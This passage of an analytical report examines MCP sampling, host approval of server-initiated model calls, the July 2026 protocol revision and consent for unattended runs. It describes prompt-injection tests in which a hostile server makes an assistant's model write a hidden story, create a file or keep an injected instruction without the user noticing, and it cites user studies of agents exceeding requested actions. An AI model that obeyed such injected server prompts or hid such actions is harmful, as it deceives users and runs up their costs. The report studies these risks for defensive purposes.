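Other libraries give developers similar choices. In MCP-Go, a library for the Go programming language, the developer registers a handler and the client answers requests automatically. The JavaScript library mcp-use lets developers do the same, but also has a component for web pages that holds each request in a queue until someone approves or rejects it, the connection closes or a time limit expires. To approve a request, the application has to supply a finished answer, so the developer can show the user the text before it goes to the server.

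With that queue, an unattended run fails safely but achieves little. At two in the morning, the audit server's request to summarise the changes in `billing` would wait until it timed out, and the server would never request a grade. The developer could fix this by answering some requests automatically, but would then again be deciding on them in advance.

Many hosts never supported sampling. A user of Cursor, another AI code editor, asked for it in *MCP Sampling Support*, a request on the company's forum, and noted that VS Code already had it. Cursor has little reason to add the feature now, because under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, new implementations should not adopt it and existing ones should move to direct calls to model providers. The audit server could still work with a host like this if the server's operator paid for the model calls, which would then bypass the host.

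## Tests of what users can see

The guides for goose, VS Code and Pydantic AI explain who can permit a sampling request but give little detail about what a user notices when one runs. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this in one coding assistant. In related work, academic researchers have examined whether hosts label server-written prompts and whether they ask the user before running a tool.

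### A normal summary on screen

Unit 42's researchers wrote a hostile server with a tool for summarising code. They based it on a demonstration server from Anthropic and connected it to a code editor whose AI assistant supports sampling. They didn't name the editor, because other products with sampling could have the same weakness. They assumed that the editor and the model work correctly and that only the server is hostile, either from the start or because someone tampered with it later.

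In each of three tests, a user asked the assistant to summarise a source file. The assistant called the tool, which sent the user's model a prompt requesting a summary and something extra.

In the first test, the extra item was a fictional story. The model wrote it along with the summary, adding about 1,000 words at the user's expense. The chat window showed only an ordinary summary. The user could have read the full text in the server's console output, but Unit 42 thought most users would have no reason to look there.

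Unit 42 traces the problem to how the assistant displayed results. The assistant summarised the tool's output again before showing it, and the story disappeared in that second summary. Condensing a long tool result is reasonable, but a summary keeps what bears on the user's question, so unrelated text is dropped first. Unit 42 cautions that other hosts may show the whole response or warn about hidden content.

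Showing the raw tool output would have exposed the story in this test, but it wouldn't always work, because the server chooses what to return. If a server kept the story and returned only the summary, the complete tool output would look normal. To catch the story, the user would have to see the model's answer before it went to the server, which is the second review that the MCP specification recommends.

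In another test, the prompt led the model to use a second tool, which wrote a file to the user's computer. The assistant mentioned the file only within the text of the summary, where a user could easily miss it. A careful reader could still have found it, unlike the story, which did not appear in the chat window at all.

In the remaining test, the model's answer included an instruction that stayed in the conversation, and the assistant answered the user's next question in pirate dialect. The user could hardly miss the change, but would have had to work out that it came from a summary requested earlier. A subtler instruction, such as one to play down security problems, might have gone unnoticed.

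These are demonstrations, and Unit 42 gives no number of attempts or success rate. It also didn't test real users. The researchers, who knew what the server was doing, judged what a user would overlook. Unit 42 doesn't report whether the assistant asked for approval before it answered the sampling requests, so users may have been told about the calls. The first test does show that a user can be at the screen, ask for the work and read the result without learning what the model wrote.

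In the nightly audit, an extra 1,000 words in each of the 60 calls would add 60,000 words a night, or about 80,000 tokens. The developer's morning report would still have 20 lines. The audit's limit of 1,000 tokens per answer would cut off most of the extra text, unless the server's operator raised the limit.

### Labels for server-written prompts

A user who sees a prompt may not know who wrote it. Each message in a sampling request has a role, and a server can give its own text the role "user", which hosts also use for what a person types. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) checked whether three hosts visually mark prompts that come from a server, and found that none did. They concluded that users of these hosts cannot tell a server's prompts from their own.

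That conclusion matters only if the hosts answer sampling requests, and Maloyan and Namiot don't state whether these hosts do. The table shows their results beside the entries in Model Context Protocol's community-maintained list, *Example Clients*, as of May 2026.

| Host and version tested | Label found | Main MCP features listed in May 2026 | Sampling listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 1.2.3 | None | Resources, prompts, tools, roots, apps | No |
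| Cursor 0.44 | None | Prompts, tools, roots, elicitation | No |
| Continue 0.9 | None | Resources, prompts, tools, apps | No |

Other evidence also suggests that Cursor doesn't support sampling. *MCP Clients*, a page on the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info, compares software makers' own documentation as of October 2026. Cursor's documentation lists five MCP features, and sampling isn't one of them. The user who asked for sampling on Cursor's forum evidently didn't have it.

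This doesn't prove that the tested versions lacked sampling. The community list is newer than the tests and may contain mistakes, and a host may have the feature even if the list doesn't show it. This can be checked directly, because a host declares to each server which requests it will answer. modelcontextprotocol.info offers a small test server that records these declarations. When the site connected Claude Code, a separate product from Claude Desktop, to this server, Claude Code declared elicitation and roots but not sampling. The same check on the three tested hosts would have shown whether they supported sampling.

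If the three hosts don't support sampling, they had no server-written prompts to display, so we can't infer from the missing labels how hosts display such prompts. A useful test would have to start with hosts that do support sampling, such as goose or VS Code. These hosts may well lack labels too. For instance, goose's guide doesn't describe any display of sampling requests.

Another problem is that the paper's example of a connection message shows the server declaring sampling, whereas in every dated revision of MCP the client declares it. This weakens the paper's claim that a server can first declare only data access and later send prompts to the model, because that depends on whether the client has agreed to answer them. The paper also refers to version 1.0 of the specification, from December 2024, but MCP's revisions are named by date and none is from that month.

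Maloyan and Namiot also measured prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. Attacks through sampling succeeded in 67.2% of trials across three models, ranging from 58.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. These rates don't show whether a user would have noticed the attacks, and Maloyan and Namiot don't identify the host program in which the sampling attacks ran.

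Their proposed remedy, AttestMCP, would label each sampling request with the server it came from, so that a client could distinguish it from the user's own prompts. Servers would also need certificates listing the features they may use, and every message would carry a code tying it to its sender. With all of AttestMCP's measures switched on, including one that requires the user's permission before data passes from one server to another, the success rate for sampling attacks fell to 11.3%. The authors don't report a result for labels alone, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from them. Their figures also rest on the assumption that users read permission requests carefully, and they acknowledge that people who see too many may click "Allow" out of habit.

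A host could label prompts without certificates, because it can already identify the connection each request arrived on. Maloyan and Namiot accept that hosts could use this to display a warning, but want the protocol to require labels because hosts could otherwise omit them. Their argument is fair and doesn't depend on the rest of AttestMCP. Certificates instead address servers that impersonate other servers.

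Labelling the prompt with the server's name would have done little in Unit 42's first test, because the user had asked for a summary and could already see that the summarising tool was running. The user needed to see the prompt's contents. Maloyan and Namiot list a similar limit of AttestMCP, which doesn't stop a properly authorised server from sending harmful content. In an unattended run, nobody would see the label unless the host saved it with the request.

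### Approving a tool and approving its model calls

According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), which compares hosts including Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Desktop, the default is for hosts to ask the user to confirm each tool call and to display the tool's name, inputs and result. A developer watching the audit in such a host would see `audit_repository`, the argument `billing` and, later, "grade B, two warnings". These are messages 1 and 8 of the exchange, and the developer would not see the six messages in between.

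Among open-source applications, most don't ask even about the tool. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, collected 1,723 of them from GitHub and used a language model to classify their code. They could settle whether there was an approval step for 1,714 applications:

- 638 applications (37.2%) stop before a tool runs and wait for the user to allow it. ChatMCP, a chat program, shows a dialog that the user has to answer.
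- 1,076 applications (62.8%) have no such step. NextChat, another chat program, passes the model's request straight to the tool and only writes a log entry.

Many applications rely on permissions set in advance, which unattended runs need. Majeed and colleagues found that 77.2% of applications let the user switch servers or tools on and off, and that 90.8% keep some kind of log. The most common combination, found in 40.0% of applications, is a log and an on/off list with no approval step. Another 3.5% have no log, on/off list or approval step.

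The study didn't examine sampling, and its main figure could mislead in either direction. When a user approves a tool, the server hasn't yet written the prompts for the model calls inside it, so approving the tool is not the same as approving those calls. An application in the 37.2% could therefore ask for approval of every tool and still answer every sampling request without telling anyone.

The tool's description may not show what the tool does either. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, point out that hosts and models typically can't see the code inside a tool. Their example is a tool that appears to write poems but has the user's model draft advertising for the server's owner. A user could approve every call to this tool without agreeing to the advertising.

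An application may not support sampling, whether or not it has an approval step for tools. Without sampling, servers can't request calls to its model, so there are no hidden calls of this kind to worry about. For example, 5ire, a desktop assistant, lets the user allow a tool once, always or never, but its entry in the May 2026 client list shows support for tools only. A 5ire user who chooses "always" won't be asked about that tool again, although the program still counts towards the 37.2%.

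The classification seems reliable. It matched hand labels in 98.3% of cases for 50 applications, and in 96.5% in a later check of 30 more. But code shows only that an approval step exists, and users may turn it off. Majeed and colleagues also excluded commercial programs whose code isn't public, and they gave a project with ten GitHub stars the same weight as a very popular one. About a fifth of the applications are tools for building or testing AI systems, and people who use those tools may have less need for an approval step.

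Zhao and colleagues ran their own attacks in Claude Desktop, Cursor and fast-agent, a framework for building agents. Their server with harmful tool code succeeded in all 15 trials with every combination of host and model. Misuse of sampling is one of several attacks that they place in this category, but they don't state which of these the server used, so it is unclear whether the result applies to sampling. They attribute the result to the hosts' failure to check whether a tool's code matches its description.

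They also tried to detect such servers in advance. One security scanner flagged none of the ten servers with harmful tool code, and another flagged seven. The first mainly reads tool descriptions, while the second has a language model inspect the source code. A company that uses a remote server usually can't inspect its code. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hosts show users all exchanges with servers. Taken literally, this would include sampling requests.

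### How often it happens

None of these studies measures how often silent calls happen in ordinary use. For a silent call to happen, the host has to answer sampling requests, a connected server has to send one, and the host has to allow it without notifying anyone. There is some evidence on the first condition and very little on the other two.

Host support for sampling is limited. The May 2026 client list shows sampling support for goose, fast-agent, Amp and Glama, among others, but not for ChatGPT, Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI. The entry for goose is already out of date, and others may be too. The site modelcontextprotocol.info compared the documentation of five programs, and only VS Code's mentions sampling. Unit 42 calls sampling an underused feature.

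In modelcontextprotocol.info's tests, the official Python library declared support for sampling only when the application supplied a function to answer sampling requests. An application can therefore use the library without allowing servers to call the model, so counting the applications built with a library that supports sampling would overstate how many allow it.

There is no comparable information on servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covers 341 client programs, but its client measurements concern how they connect and whether they use several servers at once. Neither it nor the work by Majeed and colleagues counts the servers that send sampling requests. Host makers are better placed to count them, because every request passes through their software.

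We can't use the 62.8% figure to estimate how many of the applications that support sampling show sampling requests to the user. Suppose that 10 out of 100 applications support sampling and 63 have no approval step for tools. All 10 could be among the 63, or none of them could. Even if we knew the overlap, we wouldn't know how many of the 10 show sampling requests, because that feature is separate from tool approval.

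These sources also don't document any case outside the laboratory in which a server misused a company's model through sampling, or a scheduled run made model calls its owner didn't know about. Unit 42, Maloyan and Namiot, and Zhao and colleagues all built the hostile servers they tested.

This is only weak evidence that such misuse doesn't happen. A victim of Unit 42's first test would have received a good summary and a slightly larger bill, so they would have had little reason to report anything. But the limited support for sampling gives attackers few targets, and real cases may be rare. Harmless silent calls are more likely to have happened, for example in scheduled runs of older goose releases with an extension that used sampling.

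## The July 2026 revision and the retirement of sampling

On 28 July 2026, MCP's maintainers released a revision that changed how servers send sampling requests. In it, they also advised servers to stop sending these requests and call model providers directly. The host can still show or refuse a sampling request, but it cannot do so for calls that a server makes directly to a provider, because those calls never pass through the host.

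### One tool call in several parts

Under the earlier revisions, the audit server sent its prompt in the middle of a tool call and waited for the answer. This suits a program on the user's own machine better than a large remote service. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026), the proposal behind the new method, describes a service that runs many identical copies of a server and spreads incoming messages among them. If copy A sends a question and the client's answer arrives at copy B, the answer must be passed to copy A. The operator can give all the copies a shared database, which is expensive, or route each client to the same copy every time, which fails if that copy goes down. Either way, copy A has to stay in memory for an answer that could take months or never come.

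In a multi round-trip request (MRTR), the server ends the call with a provisional result that lists what it needs, and the client makes the call again with the answers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the provisional result can contain `inputRequests`, a set of requests that the server has labelled, and `requestState`, text in which the server stores its progress. The client must return `requestState` unchanged and must not try to read it.

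For `billing`, the exchange now goes like this:

1. The client sends `tools/call` with the tool name `audit_repository` and the argument `billing`.
2. The server reads the repository and returns a result of the type `input_required`. Inside is a `sampling/createMessage` request for a summary of the changed code. This ends the first call.
3. The client runs the user's model on the prompt.
4. The client sends `tools/call` again with the same tool name and argument, a new message number, and the summary under the server's label.
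5. The server returns another `input_required` result, this time requesting a list of likely security problems, and later a third that requests the grade. After the client's fourth call, the server returns an ordinary result, "billing: grade B, two warnings".

Client and server still exchange eight messages, and the model still runs three times. But the client now sends four tool calls per repository instead of one, or 80 a night instead of 20. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) points out that over HTTP each round appears as a separate request in the server's access log, so operators can count the rounds. A company that routes its traffic through a gateway could count them too, because HTTP messages must now carry the method and tool name in their headers. Four calls for one repository would show that the server needed more from the client, but not whether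 it needed a model call.

The new method also makes late approval easier. No connection has to stay open, so a host could save the provisional result at two in the morning and let the developer approve the request at nine. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, part of the manual for the official Python library, describes saving the server's state so that a different process can continue the call later. But by default, a server built with that library rejects its own state after 600 seconds. The developer who approves at nine would get an error, and the client would have to start `billing` again from the first call, paying again for any answers it already had. The server's operator can set a longer period.

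### What MRTR rules out

A server can now send a sampling request only in reply to something the client sent. The Model Context Protocol amendment on server requests had already banned requests that were not tied to a client call, and recommended that clients answer any they received with an error. The July revision removes the channel for sending them. *Deprecated features*, another page of Model Context Protocol's Python manual, gives an example in which a server tries the old method on a new connection and gets an error because no channel exists for its request.

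Servers may return a provisional result when a client calls a tool, reads a resource (a file or other data that the server offers) or fetches a prompt template. They may not return one when the client lists the available tools, so a developer can connect to the audit server and browse its tools without causing a model call. But reading one of the server's files could cause a model call, even in a host that asks the user before using any tool.

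The May 2026 announcement of the Model Context Protocol release candidate states that "a user is never prompted out of nowhere", since every question to a user traces back to something the user or the user's agent started. The nightly audit meets this condition even though nobody is awake, because the agent starts every tool call.

Clients now declare which kinds of server request they can answer in every request they send, rather than once, on connecting. Servers must not send any kind the client hasn't declared. A host could therefore treat unattended runs differently simply by leaving sampling out of its declarations at night, and a compliant audit server would then send it no prompts. Model Context Protocol requires clients that support sampling to declare it on each request, so the host would have to behave as a client without sampling for the whole run.

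The revision doesn't require a person to see any of this, since the wording on approval is unchanged. It recommends that clients limit the rate of requests but doesn't specify a limit. Körbächer warns that nothing in the protocol stops a server from returning `input_required` forever, and advises server developers to count the rounds and stop at a sensible number.

### Automatic answers, up to ten rounds

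A developer who uses an official library doesn't have to program these steps. In the Python library, the developer registers a function that answers sampling requests and then calls the tool. The library passes each request to the function, repeats the call with the answers, and continues until it gets an ordinary result. According to the Model Context Protocol manual, "The intermediate rounds are invisible to the caller." The host's main code would call `audit_repository` once for `billing` and receive the grade, with no sign of the three model calls in between.

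A developer who wants an approval step therefore has to put it inside the registered function or take over the loop. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Handle requests from the server*, from the TypeScript library's manual, prints the server's prompt to the developer's console and returns an answer. A comment marks where a real program would run its model, but no step lets a person refuse. The library uses the same function for the old and new message orders, so a host that answered everything automatically before July can go on doing so after an update.

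The Python and TypeScript libraries stop after ten rounds by default, and so does the Ruby library, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. If the server then returns another provisional result, the tool call fails with an error. This limit stops endless loops but doesn't cap the number of model calls, because a single round can hold several requests. In an example by Roth and colleagues, one result contains a request for the user to give a GitHub username and another for the model to name the capital of France.

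If a server puts *n* sampling requests in each of *r* rounds, the client makes *r* × *n* model calls. The default limit keeps *r* at 10 or below, but the specification's page on MRTR gives no maximum for *n*. The table applies this to 20 repositories.

| Rounds per repository | Requests per round | Model calls per repository | Model calls per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 60 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 200 |
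| 10 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 10,000 |

None of these nights would exceed the limit of ten rounds per tool call. The limit is tighter for servers that give the sampled model tools, because each follow-up prompt depends on the previous answer and so needs its own round. A task with *k* rounds of tool use takes *k* + 1 model calls, so the default limit allows nine rounds of tool use. If a task needed ten rounds, the client would make ten model calls, receive an eleventh request and abandon the tool call, and the company would pay for ten answers without getting a grade.

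A developer who wants to cap the model calls themselves has to count them in the registered function or run the loop by hand. The Python library has a setting that returns each provisional result to the developer's code, and the manual suggests using it to log every request, refuse certain kinds, or set a time limit. In the TypeScript library, the developer can turn off automatic answering, and a call that needs input then fails in its first round. With either library, the company could save all 60 prompts from the nightly audit, but only if its developer knew about the setting.

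### How a client refuses

Before July, the client was supposed to report a refusal to the server as an error during the tool call, so the server could respond, for instance by returning the `billing` audit without a grade. Now, after a refusal, the client doesn't repeat the call. Model Context Protocol explains that an error message is unnecessary because the server isn't waiting for one.

This makes refusing easy for the host, but the server's operator can't tell a refusal from a crash, a lost connection or a developer who is still reading. The server also can't return a partial result. After a refusal, the host has no result for `billing` and must give its own model some explanation so the run can move on to the next repository.

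Refusing one request is harder when the server sends several together. Suppose the audit server returns a question for the developer and a prompt for the model in the same result, and the developer answers the question but refuses the model call. The client has to prepare all the requested inputs before it repeats the call. If it omits one that the server needs, the server should request it again rather than return an error, according to Model Context Protocol. The developer could then see the same prompt up to ten times before the library gave up. Questions to the user don't have this problem, because the client can state in its answer that the user declined, which it can't do in a sampling answer.

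### Why the maintainers deprecated sampling

The maintainers make changes to MCP through numbered Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging*, reports that Kurtis Van Gent, a core maintainer, filed SEP-2577 in mid-April 2026. It deprecates sampling along with roots and the protocol's own logging feature. The maintainers chose these three because few programs used them and they were complicated to support. In the text of SEP-2577, Model Context Protocol gives three reasons for retiring sampling:

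- Few clients support it, although it has been in the specification since November 2024.
- A correct implementation needs human approval, rules for choosing a model, security measures and, since November 2025, support for tool loops.
- Servers can call model providers directly, which gives them full control over the model and its settings.

In a separate discussion of security, the proposal describes sampling as the most sensitive of the three features because it exposes the client to prompt injection and data theft.

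The evidence for low adoption is a list of the clients that support sampling. It shows how many programs offer the feature but not how many people used it in those programs. The maintainers' deprecation policy, SEP-2596, allows them to retire a feature for negligible adoption, but it also states that the project has no shared usage data and relies on the word of library maintainers. Low client support is still a serious problem by itself. As Dumbris explains, server developers couldn't count on clients to answer sampling requests, so they didn't build tools that needed them, and client developers then had little reason to add support.

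The second reason, that approval is hard to implement, applies to hosts that follow the recommendation in full. goose, VS Code and Pydantic AI avoided most of that work, since none of them describes a review of each prompt and each answer. The maintainers could have recommended something simpler, such as per-server approval and a log, but SEP-2577 doesn't discuss that option. It considers making sampling an optional extension, but rejects this because existing libraries would be difficult to convert.

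### How long sampling will last

Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove sampling. Under SEP-2596, a feature stays deprecated for at least twelve months, after which the core maintainers may remove it while preparing a release or leave it in place for longer.

Under the final text of SEP-2596, removing sampling "does not require its own SEP" because the decision to deprecate it has already had public review. This contradicts the May announcement, which stated that removal would require a separate proposal. A proposal is now needed only to change the timetable or restore the feature, so anyone who wants to keep sampling would have to propose restoring it rather than wait to oppose a removal proposal.

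The maintainers can shorten the twelve months to ninety days if a feature presents an active security risk. There must be a published security advisory or documented attacks on real users, and no way to reduce the risk without removing the feature. Laboratory demonstrations like Unit 42's probably don't meet that standard, since a host can reduce the risk by refusing sampling requests.

Removing sampling from the specification won't stop old programs from using it either. A client and a server that agree to use an older revision can continue to sample under its rules. Many connections still use an older revision because clients built with the TypeScript library use the 2025 opening exchange by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. The C# library defaults to the new revision. The Ruby library lets a server written in the new style work with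 older clients by turning its `input_required` results into ordinary mid-call requests, for up to eight rounds. A company therefore can't tell from the date of its audit server which message order its host will handle.

Client makers have been adopting the revision since July, mostly for reasons other than the retirement of sampling. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced on release day that Anthropic was adding support across the Claude products. It presented the revision as a way to make servers simpler to build and scale, and to connect them to company login systems, but didn't mention sampling. In late August, the project's list showed no features as removed.

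### The same call on the server's own account

Following the maintainers' advice takes a server developer little work. The Model Context Protocol manual for TypeScript tells the developer to add a model provider's library to the server and call it with the developer's own key. Inside the tool, the line that requested sampling is "the only line that changes". `audit_repository` keeps its name and description and returns the same kind of result to the host, but messages 2 to 7 are no longer sent.

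The Python manual's table of replacements lists returning an `input_required` result as the substitute for the old form of sampling. This still uses the user's model and changes only how the request is delivered. But the same page advises against building new code on any deprecated feature. The specification and the project's list also both name direct calls to providers as the way to migrate, so the Python table is best read as a way to keep an existing server running until it migrates.

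The table compares the three arrangements that a user might meet. The entries for direct calls follow from who holds the key.

| | Sampling through the client | Direct call by a remote server | Direct call by a server on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The user or the user's company | The server's operator, who may pass the cost on | Whoever supplied the key, often the user |
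| Who holds the prompt? | The server, the host and the model provider | The server's operator and its provider | The server program and the provider |
| Which provider receives the data? | One that the host chooses | One that the operator chooses | One that the server's code or settings name |
| Who can refuse one call? | The host or the user | The operator or its provider | The server program or the provider; the user can only withdraw the key or cut the connection |
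| Who can log the content? | The server, the host and the provider | The operator and its provider | The server program and the provider |

The third arrangement is the least favourable to the user. A developer who publishes a free server for people to run on their own machines is unlikely to include a paid key, so each user would have to supply one. The server could then make as many calls as the key allows, at the user's expense, and the host couldn't see or stop any of them. Setting a spending limit with the provider would help, and using a separate key for each server would show how much each one used.

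### Does this make users safer?

Model Context Protocol describes the security effect of the deprecation as "net positive" and adds that it raises no new concerns. Unit 42's three attacks can be used to check the first claim. The extra story disappears, because a remote server that pays for its own model calls gains nothing from it. The instruction that made the assistant talk like a pirate doesn't need sampling, since a hostile server can write it into a tool result without running a model. The unrequested file becomes harder to produce, because the server can no longer prompt the model to write one, but it can still put the instruction in a tool result, which the model may follow.

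Users also gain some protection for their data, because a model that the server calls itself receives only the data the server already has. The options for adding context from other servers, such as the company's error tracker, will be removed no later than sampling itself.

The claim that there are no new concerns is correct for the deprecation notice, which by itself doesn't change how programs behave, but it is harder to accept for the migration that the maintainers recommend. Under sampling, the `billing` code goes to the audit server and to a model provider that the company has chosen, on terms it has agreed to. After the migration, the server's operator chooses the provider instead, and the company may not know which one it is, how long it keeps the code or whether it trains models on it. The operator of a remote server must also protect a provider key, which it didn't need under sampling.

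However, sampling never prevented hidden model calls, because a server could always call a provider with its own key, and a dishonest operator who wanted to hide a call would have done so. Sampling let honest developers use a model while leaving the host in control, and these are the developers who will follow the maintainers' advice. The calls that hosts will no longer see are therefore mostly ones that were probably harmless, although a company may still have good reasons to want to know where its source code goes.

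Published reactions have concentrated on other effects. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), a software company's commentary, calls the end of sampling the least visible of the three deprecations in the list of changes but also the heaviest, because whoever builds the server takes over the API key, the contract with a provider and the bill. It still considers twelve months enough time to plan for this. Dumbris notes that no other feature let a server consult the client's model partway through a task, but approves of a smaller protocol and thinks that coordination between agents belongs outside it. Neither commentary discusses what the host can no longer see.

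With a remote audit server, the company no longer pays for 60 model calls a night that it may never have known about, and its model no longer receives prompts that the server wrote. But the company can also no longer read, change or refuse those prompts, or choose who processes them. The host can only decide whether to call `audit_repository`, and the company has to get any further information from the server's operator.

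How much a company loses depends on the host it used. A user of an older goose release, which answered these calls without asking the user, loses very little and gets a smaller bill. A developer who relied on the sampling log in VS Code's Local harness loses more, because that log has no entries to audit once the server calls a provider directly.

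## Consent and notice for unattended runs

Sampling will stay in the protocol until at least July 2027, and longer on older connections. In the meantime, a company that runs the nightly audit has to decide beforehand what the server may do, because nobody will be present during the run. That decision is consent only if the person making it knows what they are agreeing to, has the authority to agree and could have refused.

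### What a person has to know

A person needs answers to six questions to judge the audit server's model calls. The table compares these questions with the fields that Model Context Protocol defines for a sampling request.

| Question | What the request contains | In the nightly audit |
|---|---|---|
| Which server is asking? | Nothing, but the host knows which connection it came over | The audit server, which an outside firm runs |
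| What data does the prompt hold? | The prompt, any system prompt and any request for added context | Changed code and package lists from 20 repositories |
| Which model runs, and on whose account? | Only the server's preferences, since the host chooses | One model, on the company's account |
| How many calls will there be? | A length limit for this answer, but nothing about later calls | 60 a night |
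| Which tools can the model use? | Definitions of any tools on offer | None |
| What may the answers trigger? | Nothing | A grade for each repository |

Even a developer who read every prompt would have to learn from the server's operator how many calls the server makes and how it uses the answers. That use can matter more than the cost. Suppose the company's release system holds back any repository with a grade below C. One sampling answer about `billing` could then stop Friday's release, and a developer who thought they were allowing a few short summaries has not agreed to that.

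### The GDPR's definition of consent

Article 4(11) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators have applied since 2018, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The GDPR covers only personal data, so most of the source code in the audit falls outside it, but the definition is still a useful test of consent to model calls.

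Consent has to be specific. IDPC's *Conditions for Valid Consent*, guidance from Malta's data protection authority, rejects blanket requests that cover several purposes. By that standard, the company could let the audit server use the model to grade repositories, but consent given through a single switch that let every connected server use it for anything would not be valid. Article 7 also requires a request for consent in a written declaration to be clearly distinguishable from other matters. Installing a server shouldn't count as permission for its model calls, as it did in older goose releases.

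Consent also has to be informed. According to Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR*, Recital 42 requires at least that the person know who controls the data and for what purposes. This doesn't require anyone to read each prompt, so it allows permission in advance, but it also doesn't cover the number of calls or the tools. Consent must be unambiguous too, so a setting that a host's maker switched on and the user never touched doesn't count. Whether consent is freely given depends partly on whether a service demands more than it needs. The audit server needs a model to write its grades, but it would have no good reason to withhold a plain list of changed files from a company that refused the model calls.

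Under Article 7 of the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. A manager who allowed the audit server with one click should be able to stop it just as easily, even halfway through a run. Calls already made would remain valid, just as withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. Whoever relies on consent must also be able to demonstrate it, and since a sampling result has no field for recording consent, the host has to keep the evidence.

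### Who can agree to what

The account holder pays for the model and has a contract with its provider. In the audit, the account holder is the company. An engineering manager might act for the company, and can agree to the cost and the choice of provider.

The developer who schedules the audit is the workflow's operator. They can agree to its timing and scope, as far as the company has authorized them to. Access to `billing` doesn't by itself entitle a developer to send its code to an outside firm.

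Other people's data may also end up in the prompts. Suppose someone copied 50 real customer records into a test file in `billing` and edited the file yesterday. The audit server includes the change in its first prompt, and the customers' names go to the model provider. Neither the manager nor the developer can consent for these customers, because the GDPR defines consent as an indication of the person's own wishes. The company would need another legal ground for using the records this way or would have to keep them out of the prompt. Keeping them out is simpler, since grading a repository doesn't require customer names.

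### How people answer permission prompts

The published figures on approval cover agents' commands and tool calls rather than sampling requests, but the user's task is similar. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so even careful readers would approve most of them. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they do object when asked about the direction of the work.

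Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in them. Testers in a practice environment also have less to lose than developers working on their own code, but their stakes were the same throughout the session, so low stakes don't easily explain the decline in refusals.

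Many users stop answering permission prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The study sampled interactive users who signed up after 19 September 2025, when manual approval was the default, according to the Greek Courier's repost, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

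*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 36% for access to the internet, external services or connected tools, the category closest to an MCP server. Among developers who review code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

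Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys used volunteers who described their own habits. The gap between the 47.7% who say they read carefully and the 13.6% who caught a dangerous command suggests that people overestimate their attention, although the two studies measured different things.

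### Four ways to handle the requests

A company could ask someone about every call. This gives the person the most detail, but they are unlikely to use it for long. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in 20. If the audit needed 120 reviews, the developer would pass that point during the ninth repository. Frequent prompts also make unattended work impossible. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They found that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, with no way to approve in advance. They concluded that users often have to choose between many prompts and automated review that they can neither see nor control.

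The company can give a server standing permission once, as in VS Code, and the audit can then run at night. But the manager has then agreed to whatever the server sends next month, including longer prompts or ten times as many calls.

Adding limits to a standing permission gives the host numbers and conditions it can check. Ordinary code can check a count against a limit of 60 without a model or a person having to judge anything. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that 12 enforce their rules in a similarly predictable way.

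The host could also refuse every request when nobody is present. This protects the company's money and data, but by itself it leaves the audit without any grades.

| Arrangement | What happens at two in the morning | What the company has agreed to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every call | The run waits or fails | Each prompt and answer, if someone reads them | Attention runs out |
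| Standing permission per server | All calls go ahead | Anything the server requests | Nothing caps the cost or the data |
| Standing permission with limits | Calls within the limits go ahead | A defined set of calls | Harmful text can fit within the limits |
| Refusal when nobody is present | No calls go ahead | Nothing | The audit produces no grades |

Permission in advance also depends on people being willing to decide in advance, and some evidence suggests they aren't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Some participants decided on each action as it came up. Others set a rule of "allow", "ask"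 or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action individually.

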